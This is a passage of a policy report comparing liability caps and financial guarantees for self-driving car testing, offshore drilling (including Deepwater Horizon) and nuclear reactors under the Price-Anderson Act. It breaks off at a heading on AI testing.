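British law has long required every motor policy to cover injury to other people without limit. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an approved vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victims and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective, which could take years and a team of experts. The insurer takes on that dispute and has the money and motive to pursue it.

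Unlimited cover is practical for ordinary crashes because even a terrible crash injures a limited number of people, and an insurer can spread the cost over millions of policies and buy reinsurance. Unlimited cover would be harder to provide for a robotaxi fleet with a single insurer. If a bad software update caused 100 crashes, that insurer would be liable without limit for all of them but could pay only as much as its capital and reinsurance covered.

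Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's owner liable for injuries without proof of fault. It normally caps this liability at €5 million per accident, but doubles the cap to €10 million when an automated driving function caused the harm. A victim who can prove fault may claim more. By doubling the cap, the German legislature accepted that automation could make a single accident worse, or at least that victims of automated driving should have more protection.

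The difference between a limit per accident and a limit per company is largest when many cars fail together. If German courts treated 100 crashes from one bad update as separate accidents, the injury caps would add up to €1 billion. In California, the guarantee for the same crashes would be $5 million, or $50,000 per crash. California does not cap what the company owes, so a rich company might pay more there than in Germany, but a poor one would leave most of its victims with nothing.

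### The case for a low fixed sum

A low guarantee lets small companies test. A start-up with five cars may be able to buy $5 million of cover but not $100 million. Shavell's concern about shutting out good projects is especially relevant here, because self-driving cars may prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. If a higher guarantee delayed a safer technology by even a year, the delay might cause more deaths than the guarantee would prevent during testing.

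Companies can also move their tests to a state with fewer rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a test permit, and Uber took the cars to Arizona. The dispute was over the permit, not the guarantee, but it showed how easily a company could move. California's guarantee would not have covered anyone the cars injured in Arizona.

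A fixed sum is also easy to administer. The DMV can check a $5 million bond in minutes, whereas the FAA needs physical models, a contractor and years of argument to set its amounts. Because a fixed sum requires no calculation, there are no underlying assumptions to lobby over.

Finally, many of the largest test fleets have belonged to companies that could pay a large judgment themselves. Alphabet owns Waymo and Amazon owns Zoox. As long as these parents are willing to pay their subsidiaries' liabilities, raising the guarantee would add little for victims. But a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, and it can change its mind about paying them. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, then stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A regulator that relies on a parent's wealth could ask the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's liabilities in writing, which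 would cost a careful company very little.

The arguments for open entry and simplicity support a low guarantee for small fleets more than a uniform guarantee for all fleets. California already counts each company's vehicles to set its permit fee. If it required $500,000 per vehicle, a company with 10 cars would still guarantee $5 million, while one with 950 cars, the number Cruise recalled, would guarantee $475 million, close to the ceiling for a rocket launch. Insurers might not sell that much cover for a single fleet at a reasonable price. A company with 20 trucks would guarantee only $10 million, far less than a lawsuit over one truck crash can cost, so trucks would need a separate, higher minimum.

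## Offshore drilling: a scale that stopped far below the worst spill

California requires the same guarantee for every test fleet, but US law requires a larger one from offshore drillers whose wells could spill more oil, up to a maximum of $150 million. A 2010 spill from a well in the Gulf of Mexico cost the companies involved about $67 billion, roughly 450 times that maximum.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 governs both the guarantee and what a company owes after a spill. Congress passed it after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil.

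### What a driller owes after a spill

The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* explains that the Act first makes one "responsible party" answerable. For an offshore well, this is the company that holds the lease or permit for the area, even if it hired someone else to drill. Victims therefore don't have to find out which contractor made the mistake.

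The responsible party is strictly liable unless it can show that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party. Its own contractors do not count as unconnected. If several companies share the lease, each is liable for the whole sum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010).

The company must pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill. It must also pay for damage to natural resources and property, lost profits and earnings, lost tax revenue, lost subsistence fishing and hunting, and extra public services. In 1990 Congress capped payments for these other damages at $75 million per spill. Under that cap, if a spill cost $300 million to clean up and did $500 million of other damage, the company would owe $375 million.

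The company loses the cap on its liability if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety, construction or operating rules. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up. Courts may take years to decide whether any of this happened. The office that manages the federal spill fund has warned that liability limits are "not usually well defined until long after response".

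States can add their own liability. King (2010), in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster*, noted that Louisiana law could make a company pay up to $350 million in damages.

### A cap that follows consumer prices

The Act told the president to raise the cap at least every three years in line with consumer prices, but no administration raised it for offshore wells for 24 years. By 2011 the cap should have been about $125 million. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which regulates offshore leases, made the first increase (BOEM, 2014).

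| Year of the rule | Cap on damages other than clean-up |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $75 million |
| 2014 | $133.65 million |
| 2018 | $137.66 million |
| 2023 | $167.81 million |

The Federal Register's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* shows that BOEM set the 2023 cap by adjusting the old one only for inflation. The consumer price index rose 21.9%, from 240.007 in 2016 to 292.655 in 2022, so BOEM raised the cap by the same percentage. The calculation did not account for a well's depth or pressure, its distance from the shore, or the number of people who fish nearby.

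BOEM said it had "no discretion" over the adjustment. According to JPT's *BOEM raises liability for oil spills from offshore facilities*, the agency could not have raised the cap further without new legislation. The 2023 cap is worth almost exactly what $75 million was worth in 1990, although companies now drill in much deeper water and the largest spill in US history has happened since then.

### A guarantee that rises with the size of the spill

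The guarantee is a separate requirement, and it does depend on how dangerous a facility is. BOEM's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes* gives the scale for federal waters:

| Worst-case spill | Guarantee amount |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 and up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million |
| Over 35,000 and up to 70,000 barrels | $70 million |
| Over 70,000 and up to 105,000 barrels | $105 million |
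| Over 105,000 barrels | $150 million |

The guarantee is $1,000 per barrel at the top of each of the first three bands. The scale starts lower in state waters, at $10 million for spills of up to 10,000 barrels.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *How do I determine the worst case oil-spill discharge volume?* sets a well's worst case at four times the oil that would escape in the first 24 hours if nothing held it back. A well that could release 5,000 barrels a day has a worst case of 20,000 barrels and needs a $35 million guarantee. One that could release 20,000 barrels a day has a worst case of 80,000 barrels and needs a $105 million guarantee. A well reaches the top band when its flow exceeds 26,250 barrels a day, and a well that could flow ten times as fast needs no larger guarantee.

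A company that offers $150 million doesn't have to estimate its worst case, so the regulator can't learn from the guarantee rules how far the most dangerous wells exceed the scale. A company with several facilities has to guarantee only the highest amount that applies to any one of them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How much OSFR must I demonstrate?* (OSFR stands for oil spill financial responsibility). A company with twenty platforms that each require $35 million therefore has to guarantee only $35 million in total, even though one hurricane could damage several of them.

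The scale has advantages over California's fixed sum. A driller with a modest well can give a smaller guarantee, and the regulator needs one engineering estimate instead of the thousands of simulated accidents that the FAA uses for rockets. But volume is a rough measure of harm. The *Exxon Valdez* spill cost about $3 billion in clean-up and damage to natural resources, or more than $11,000 per barrel, which is over ten times the scale's rate. The Ixtoc I well off Mexico released about 3.5 million barrels in 1979 and 1980, 13 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez*, yet King reports that it did no significant damage on shore.

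The ceiling looks more reasonable beside the American record before 2010. According to industry figures that King cites, there had been 17 well blowouts in US waters since 1964, which together spilled about 249,000 barrels. Half spilled 400 barrels or less. The largest, off Santa Barbara in 1969, spilled about 100,000, just under the 105,000 at which the scale's last step began. Whether or not the regulators intended it, their scale covered the range of past American blowouts and little beyond. The Ixtoc well, however, had already released more than 30 times as much oil as the Santa Barbara blowout.

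### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. It had nearly finished drilling the Macondo well for BP, under about 5,000 feet of water. Oil flowed from the well for almost three months. A federal court later found that 4.0 million barrels had escaped from the reservoir and 3.19 million of them had entered the sea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023). That was about 13 times as much as all 17 earlier blowouts combined.

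In June 2010, government scientists estimated that the well was leaking 35,000 to 60,000 barrels a day. That is 140,000 to 240,000 barrels over four days, so the well belonged in the top band. The table shows what the guarantee would have been under less restrictive versions of the scale.

| Basis | Amount |
|---|---|
| The scale as written | $150 million |
| $1,000 per barrel for four days of flow, with no ceiling | Up to $240 million |
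| $1,000 per barrel for all the oil that entered the sea | $3.2 billion |
| What the companies paid, in 2018 dollars | About $67 billion |

Removing the ceiling would have added at most $90 million. The assumption that a blowout lasts four days had a much larger effect, making the amount too small by a factor of about 13. The low sum per barrel reduced it by a further factor of about 21. The $67 billion somewhat overstates the harm because it includes penalties as well as compensation, but subtracting the penalties would still leave far more than $3.2 billion.

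Most of the money came from BP, which owned 65% of the well. Anadarko owned 25% and MOEX Offshore 10%. BP promised early on to pay "all legitimate claims", and in June 2010 it agreed with the Obama administration to put $20 billion into an independent claims facility. By February 2011 the facility had received about 680,000 claims and paid $3.4 billion on 256,000 of them. BP's *Annual Financial Report* records a charge of $40.9 billion for the spill in 2010. Its two partners later contributed about $5 billion in settlements with BP. BP was still paying 15 years after the spill, with settlement payments of $1.2 billion in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

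BP might have refused to pay damages above $75 million until a court decided whether the cap applied. In September 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap, but by then fishermen and hotel owners would have waited more than four years. Under heavy political pressure, BP chose to pay them sooner.

Insurance covered only a small part of the cost. BP insured itself through Jupiter, a captive insurer in Guernsey that could pay up to $700 million, according to Business Insurance's *BP can tap captive for $700M in loss of rig* (2010). King wrote that BP bought no outside insurance, though *Deepwater Horizon torrent of oil flood of insurance issues*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, mentions some cover through Lloyd's of London. Milliman also cited an early estimate that insured losses across all parties could exceed $3.5 billion, a figure less than a tenth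 of BP's charge. BP tried to claim on $750 million of insurance held by Transocean, the rig's owner, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim, according to The Texas Tribune.

The $150 million guarantee was about 0.2% of the final bill, so victims were relying on BP's own finances. BP had net assets of about $100 billion at the end of 2009. Its market value more than halved within ten weeks of the explosion, but it could sell oilfields and keep paying.

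### If a small company had owned the well

Suppose a company with $500 million of its own and a $150 million insurance policy had drilled the same well alone. It would have met the guarantee requirement. After the blowout, the company and its insurer could have paid at most $650 million, and the federal spill fund could have added up to $1 billion, the limit at the time. The total of $1.65 billion is about 2.5% of what BP and the others paid. It is about a sixth of the $10 billion that BP had spent on the response alone by early 2011, so the government would have had to pay for most of the clean-up or leave the oil where it was.

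With $500 million to lose and $67 billion of possible costs, this company would also have stopped spending on care when another dollar could still prevent more than $130 of harm.

A well like Macondo costs more than $100 million to drill, which keeps the smallest companies out. The companies that do drill such wells usually have partners, and since every leaseholder is liable for the whole sum, one rich partner can be enough to protect the victims. But the guarantee rules don't require a rich partner. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) acknowledges that a similar spill by different companies could have a different outcome.

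### The trust fund and its flat levy

The spill fund is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the Coast Guard manages. It pays for urgent clean-up when the responsible party is unknown, unwilling or unable to pay. It also compensates people whose claims the responsible party has rejected or left unsettled for 90 days. The government can then try to recover the money from the responsible party. A responsible party that has paid more than its cap can claim the excess from the fund.

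Congress created the fund in 1986 but gave it no money until 1990, when a levy of 5 cents a barrel took effect. The levy lapsed at the end of 1994, returned in 2006 and later rose to 9 cents. The balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, of which at most $750 million can go to damaged natural resources. The limit was $1 billion until Congress raised it in December 2022. It stops one disaster from emptying the fund, but it would also make most of the $9.6 billion unavailable in the worst disaster.

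The government came close to the old limit in 2010 even though BP was cooperating. By November it had spent or committed more than $690 million from the fund, and BP's repayments did not reduce the total counted towards the limit. BP's direct payments to victims and clean-up crews did not count towards it.

For smaller spills, the fund has worked much as Congress intended. GAO found in 2007 that 51 spills since 1990 had each cost more than $1 million, and that ten of them led to claims on the fund because the costs exceeded the ship's liability cap.

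The levy does little to make drilling safer, because it charges the same amount per barrel whatever the risk. Suppose two wells each produce 10 million barrels a year. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a blowout that costs the fund $1.5 billion, and the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected cost to the fund is $1.5 million a year for the first well and $15,000 for the second. A levy based on risk would be 15 cents a barrel for the first and 0.15 cents for the second. The 9-cent levy raises $900,000 a year from each.

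Refiners, not drillers, pay the levy on the crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on the petroleum products they bring in, according to NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025). Argus Media reports that refiners and importers usually pass the levy on to their customers. Levies on imported oil and on oil from a Texas field hundreds of miles inland help cover the risk of offshore blowouts. A well generates no levy until it produces oil, and Macondo had not produced any when it blew out.

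A flat levy would matter less if every spiller could repay the fund, because the threat of repayment would encourage drillers to take care. The levy weakens this incentive most when the spiller is insolvent or keeps its liability cap, because other companies' customers then pay for the damage. Michigan's old fund for leaking fuel tanks had the same defect.

### The reforms that Congress debated in 2010

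Within months of the explosion, members of Congress proposed raising the $75 million cap, in some bills to $10 billion, or abolishing it. Supporters of these proposals argued that the cap encouraged companies to take risks because others would bear part of the damage. Some called the cap a subsidy to the offshore industry and said that a lower cap meant a larger subsidy.

Opponents replied that insurers could not provide enough cover. In July 2010 King put the whole market's capacity for offshore liability at $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion, and its capacity for policies that met the guarantee requirement at no more than $200 million. Major oil companies could insure themselves, as BP had, but smaller companies could not and might have to leave the Gulf, with the majors taking over their share of production.

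Supporters of higher caps replied that the insurance market might grow if the law created demand. In September 2010, for instance, the reinsurer Munich Re advertised cover of $10 billion to $20 billion. Supporters also said that companies that cannot afford the potential costs of drilling should not drill.

Taken literally, the second answer would require a guarantee of $67 billion, which hardly any company could afford, and Shavell's analysis suggests that the best minimum is often well below the worst possible harm. But the fear for small drillers was also overstated, since many of them work in shallow water on old, low-pressure wells that could never spill millions of barrels. If the scale kept rising above 105,000 barrels, their guarantees would stay the same, and only companies that drill the most dangerous wells would need larger ones. Boomhower's evidence from Texas suggests that when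 a guarantee does drive small producers out, most of their output moves to firms with better environmental records.

Most of the debate was about the cap on liability, but the guarantee mattered more in the case that worried people, a huge spill by a company that could not pay. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2011 that if Congress raised only the cap, a company could meet its guarantee requirement and still go bankrupt after paying a small fraction of the damage. For a rich company, abolishing the cap might have changed less than it seemed, because the cap does not apply if a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill.

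The Congressional Research Service listed several other options. Congress could raise the guarantee in stages to give insurers time to adjust, or have the whole industry pay into a pool, as nuclear operators do after an accident. It could also vary the cap with the risk, as it already did for oil tankers, where the cap was about 50% higher for single-hulled ships than for double-hulled ones. But the service knew of no comprehensive study of which features of offshore wells made a spill more likely or more harmful. Congress could also leave the system alone, on the grounds that catastrophic spills are rare and preparing for them might cost more than it was worth.

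In July 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the cap for offshore facilities. The Senate put a similar bill on its calendar but never voted on it. By March 2011, less than a year after the explosion, interest in Congress was fading.

### The rules in 2026

Congress has still not changed the cap itself, which has risen only through inflation adjustments, most recently in 2023. BOEM must review the cap at least every three years and raise it if prices have risen by 3% or more. Prices have risen by about 10% since the last calculation, so an increase to around $185 million is due.

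The guarantee scale has no such formula. In February 2026, the regulation still had the same bands and a top amount of $150 million. If that amount had grown at the same rate as the cap since 1990, it would now be about $336 million. A company in the lowest band guarantees $35 million but can owe $167.8 million in damages, plus the entire cost of the clean-up.

BOEM has been working on narrower questions. PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Firms Must Update Spill Cleanup Financial Proofs* (2026) summarises a policy under which a guarantor is liable only for spills that happen while its guarantee is in force. In March the Interior Department proposed replacing its 2024 rule on guarantees for dismantling old platforms, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. Dismantling is a known obligation with its own guarantee, and the proposal does not affect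 the amounts for spills.

The trust fund lost its main source of income when the levy expired on 31 December 2025 (IRS, *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration*, 2026). Congress had not renewed the levy by June 2026, when The Tax Adviser noted that it had lapsed and returned twice before. The fund can operate without the levy for some time, because it earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than it had been spending in a typical year.

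## Nuclear power: a guarantee shared by the whole industry

Owners of US nuclear reactors promise to pay after an accident, even one at another company's plant, whereas the oil-spill fund collects money before a spill. Together with private insurance, these promises come to about $16.3 billion for one accident, more than 100 times the largest guarantee for an offshore well.

The arrangement comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies when it licenses reactors.

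### The layers and the sum above them

The first layer is the $500 million of liability insurance that every site with a large reactor must have. A large reactor is one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States.

If an accident at a reactor causes more than $500 million in harm to the public, the owners of all the large reactors owe a retrospective premium of up to $158.026 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if that is not enough. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, counts 95 reactors in the scheme: 94 operating reactors and a closed one at San Onofre in California.

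| Layer | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.901 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

The amounts per site and per reactor were still the same in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 10* (2026). The NRC last adjusted the premium for inflation in 2023 and must adjust it at least every five years.

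The second layer would pay out slowly, because an owner owes at most $24.714 million per reactor per year for one accident. The owners of all 95 reactors would together pay about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take seven annual payments.

The $16.3 billion is also the liability cap. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president must send Congress an estimate of the damage and a plan for compensating victims. The Act's stated goal is "full and prompt compensation", but the Act does not specify where money above the cap would come from, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out. Victims would depend on Congress to approve that money, as they would after a very large rocket accident.

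Below the cap, the Act makes it fairly easy for victims to claim compensation. The cover extends to anyone who may be liable, including the reactor's designers and suppliers, so victims can simply claim against the operator. After a severe release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so a victim has to prove the injury or damage, its cost, and that the radiation caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. People near a plant have few alternatives, since ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

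### How Congress sized the layers

In the mid-1950s the government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would not sell enough cover for a major accident. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, describes the Act's two aims as ensuring that victims would be paid and removing this obstacle to private investment.

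Insurers formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover, four times as much as they had ever offered another American industry. Congress made that sum the first layer of compensation, added up to $500 million of government money, and capped liability at the total, $560 million.

The first layer still depends on what insurers will sell. The Act requires "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" (InsuranceNewsNet, *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*). That amount has not kept up with inflation. The insurers' original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, but the limit in 2019 was $450 million. The limit rose to $500 million in January 2024.

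In 1975, Congress added retrospective premiums of $5 million per reactor to replace the government's share. The total grew as the NRC licensed more large reactors, reaching 80 in November 1982. Eighty premiums came to $400 million and the first layer of insurance was then $160 million, so private money covered the full $560 million liability cap. But the cap had not changed in 25 years, and inflation had reduced its value from about $5 billion to $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars.

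In 1988 Congress raised the premium to $63 million per reactor, which lifted the total to more than $7 billion. It chose the figure as a compromise between providing more for victims and not overburdening the owners. Congress has therefore based both layers on what insurers and owners could pay rather than on an estimate of what an accident could cost.

### Whether the owners could pay

The $15 billion of retrospective premiums is not held in a fund. Each owner must show every year that it could pay, using a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or financial statements that show enough cash. If an owner fails to pay, the insurers' pool can advance up to $30 million for one accident. The NRC can also pay on the owner's behalf, place a lien on all its property and suspend its licence.

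Arceneaux and colleagues examined the 2018 accounts of a sample of reactor owners. They concluded that these companies could afford annual charges of $20 million to $50 million per reactor, but that smaller owners and those with several reactors might have trouble paying more than $50 million. The present limit of $24.7 million is within the affordable range.

However, a severe accident could weaken all the owners at once. If the NRC closed similar reactors for safety checks, their owners would lose income in the same years they owed premiums. Ordinary closures also shrink the layer, since each reactor that leaves the scheme removes about $166 million. The number of operating US reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

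### A formula for test reactors

Owners of smaller reactors do not owe retrospective premiums. Most research and test reactors are in this group, and the NRC sets their guarantees by thermal power, the heat a reactor produces.

| Thermal power | Guarantee amount |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 kilowatts | $1 million |
| Over 10 kilowatts and up to 1 megawatt | $1.5 million |
| Over 1 and up to 10 megawatts, with exceptions that include testing facilities | $2.5 million |
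| Others below the threshold for the second layer | $4.5 million to $74 million, by formula |

If the NRC classes a 5-megawatt reactor as a testing facility, the formula applies and the owner must guarantee at least $4.5 million. The owner of an ordinary research reactor of the same power guarantees $2.5 million.

The formula is:

guarantee = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

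To find the population factor, the owner draws a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of its power in megawatts. For every town or district at least partly inside the circle, the owner divides the population by the square of the distance from the reactor to the district's centre, then adds up the results. The factor is 1 for totals up to 1,000, 1.2 up to 3,000, and 1.4 up to 5,000. It rises by 0.2 for every further 2,000, to a maximum of 2.0 for totals above 9,000.

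Take an invented test reactor with a thermal power of 64 megawatts. The circle has a radius of eight miles and includes three places:

| Place | Population | Distance in miles | Population ÷ distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 2,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Town | 24,000 | 4 | 1,500 |
| City | 98,000 | 7 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 4,000 |

The total of 4,000 gives a factor of 1.4. The base amount is $185 × 64,000, or $11.84 million. Multiplying by 1.4 gives $16.58 million, which the rule rounds up to the next $100,000, so the guarantee is $16.6 million. The same reactor would need a guarantee of $11.9 million in open country and $23.7 million next to a large city.

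This is one of the few rules that tie the guarantee for a test to the harm the test could do. Applying it takes only a map and a census, while the FAA's approach requires a simulation. The village has a twelfth of the town's population but counts for a third as much because it is closer to the reactor. But the guarantee rises much more slowly than the population total. Moving a reactor from a site with a total of 900 to one with 90,000 puts 100 times as many people at risk, by the formula's own measure, and only doubles the guarantee.

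The $74 million ceiling equals the most coverage that insurers would sell for any reactor in 1966. The first layer for large reactors has since grown to almost seven times that amount. A reactor reaches the ceiling at 400 megawatts of thermal power in open country and at 200 megawatts near a large city.

The government covers the next $500 million of harm from these reactors. In the worked case it would provide 97% of the $516.6 million available, so the owner's insurer has little at stake in a disaster. Universities and other non-profit educational institutions are exempt from the guarantee, and the government covers harm above $250,000 from their reactors. Federal agencies are exempt as well.

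The 100-megawatt threshold also favours new designs made up of several small reactors. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that one policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and its owner would owe no retrospective premiums. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would count as a single reactor, so their owner would owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. In 2026 the NRC proposed licensing rules for microreactors that would also amend its regulations on financial guarantees.

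### How the insurers price and inspect plants

One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the first-layer cover. In 2019 it had 23 member companies, which kept about two thirds of the risk and passed on the rest. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

The pool has never had to pay for a disaster, so its underwriters set premiums by judgement rather than from past disaster claims. They consider the reactor's type, use, power and containment, the people and property nearby, and the plant's operating record. Power and location affect the premium most. The underwriters compare each reactor's record with those of all the others they insure, then add a charge or give a discount.

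The pool's own engineers gather some of this information. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that they inspect plants to help set premiums and to recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a monitoring body the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident, also inspect plants. As with any capped policy, the insurers have no financial stake in harm above the cap, which is $500 million.

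The pool's unusual refund scheme gives each plant's operator a stake in the other plants' safety records, because an expensive accident at any plant would reduce everyone's refund. The pool holds about three quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then returns whatever the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008.

Operators also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. In 2019 it had taken on 27% of the pool's liability risk. It employs nuclear engineers to help its members prevent losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. One member's carelessness costs the other members money, unlike in a captive insurer with a single owner.

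### Why operators watch one another

Suppose a badly run reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up all the layers. Such an accident would leave the owners of the other 94 reactors owing $15.6 billion between them, which is an expected $15.6 million a year. An outside review that halved the risk would save them $7.8 million a year, so together they should be willing to pay $1 million for it. But the owner of a single reactor would save only $83,000 a year, and would rather let someone else pay. Operators therefore need a joint body, such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to do the checking.

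Nobody has measured how much of this checking results from the premiums. Operators also fear that one accident could bring stricter rules for everyone or turn the public against nuclear power, and this fear may well be the stronger motive.

Sharing the payment also weakens the incentive for the operator, who controls the risk, to prevent accidents. If a company's only reactor causes $16.3 billion of harm, the company owes the same $166 million as the owner of any other reactor, about 1% of the total. It would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason for care, but that loss does not depend on how many people the accident harms. The premium is also the same for well-run and badly run reactors, a defect it shares with the flat levy on oil. A similar scheme for AI developers would have to address both problems.

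### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and investigators detected no health effects, but many families left the area.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurers opened an office within three days. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* reports that the insurers paid about $1.2 million in living expenses to 3,170 claimants and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. They asked families to return any money they did not need, and some did. In 1981 the insurers settled a combined lawsuit for $25 million, of which $20 million was for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund.

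The last lawsuit ended in 2003. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million, of which roughly $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. This was about half of the $140 million of insurance that the plant had at the time of the accident, so nobody had to pay a retrospective premium, and no accident since has required one.

Cleaning up the reactor itself cost about $973 million and took 12 years. The Price-Anderson Act does not cover damage to the operator's own plant. The NRC worried that an operator might be unable to afford such a clean-up, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site.

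Three Mile Island shows that the first layer can pay thousands of small claims quickly. Paying claims from the second layer would be much harder, because the money would come from dozens of companies over seven years, and a court would have to approve a plan for distributing it before payments could exceed 15% of the total.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law did not cap the liability of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), but it required a guarantee of only ¥120 billion, about $1.1 billion at 2019 exchange rates.

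Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The guarantee was a little over 1% of that amount. A broader estimate that includes the cost of replacing power from idled plants and harm to Japan's reputation exceeds $200 billion.

TEPCO could not pay such sums alone. In May 2011 it accepted state support and agreed in return to pay compensation without an upper limit, make deep cost cuts and cooperate with an investigation into its management. The government created a new institution to pay victims, backed it with up to ¥5 trillion (about $60 billion) in special bonds, and made Japan's other nuclear power companies contribute. This shared payment resembled the American one, but Japan arranged it only after the accident.

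The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would be $47.8 billion if three reactors at one US site failed in the same way. This assumes that each reactor counts as a separate accident, so every owner would owe three premiums. The annual charge would then be about $74 million per reactor, well above the $50 million at which some owners might have trouble paying. Even if everyone paid, the $47.8 billion would cover only about half of what Fukushima's victims were owed.

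### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap spares nuclear companies part of the cost of the worst accidents, which lowers their insurance bills and gives them an unfair advantage over other electricity producers. The Act's supporters reply that it has given victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

The value of the cap depends on how likely such accidents are. Operators estimate the cost and probability of severe accidents when they apply to renew a licence, and Arceneaux and colleagues collected the most expensive case from each of five plants. The table uses three of the reactors, with costs in 2019 dollars. The expected loss is the cost above $16.3 billion multiplied by the yearly probability of the accident.

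| Reactor | Cost outside the plant | Chance per year | Expected loss above the cap, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 2, Michigan | $56.8 billion | 1 in 139,000 | $292,000 |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | $29.7 billion | 1 in 532,000 | $25,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 1, New York | $6.1 billion | 1 in 324,000 | $0 |

The subsidy is small on these figures, but they leave out less extreme accidents that would still exceed the cap. An insurer would charge much more than the expected loss for such a rare and enormous risk. The figures also depend on the operators' own probability estimates.

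The historical accident rate suggests a higher figure. The world's reactors have had two accidents of the worst class, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 per 10,000. If a US reactor had the same yearly chance of doing $90 billion of harm, its expected loss above the cap would be about $7.4 million a year, 25 times the figure for Fermi 2. The total for the whole industry would be about $700 million a year. This estimate is probably too high for American plants, because Chernobyl's design was very different and the NRC tightened its rules after Fukushima, but we can't tell how much too high from only two accidents.

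Even $7.4 million a year is less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a typical large reactor, so the cap does little to make nuclear electricity look cheap. It could still affect safety, because that sum would pay for many extra precautions at a single plant.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, defends the cap by pointing out that the government also insures against floods, crop failures and bank collapses, and that the law limits liability for oil spills. These examples show that such arrangements are common, but the cap still subsidizes the nuclear industry.

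A better defence is that, as with offshore drilling, unlimited liability does little for victims if the company cannot pay. If an accident did $40 billion of harm, an operator worth $10 billion could pay at most $10 billion, while the Act would provide $16.3 billion. Victims could claim both sums if Congress kept the layers but removed the cap.

The insurers object that without a cap every supplier would want its own policy, which would use up cover now available to the plants. Companies have also repeatedly told Congress that they would leave the industry without a cap. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Japan built dozens of reactors without capping operators' liability, although its law protected suppliers by directing claims to the operator.

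Congress sided with the industry in March 2024, when it extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. A draft of the NRC's 2021 report had recommended only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as old reactors closed and new designs appeared.

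## What AI tests have done, and what developers and insurers could pay

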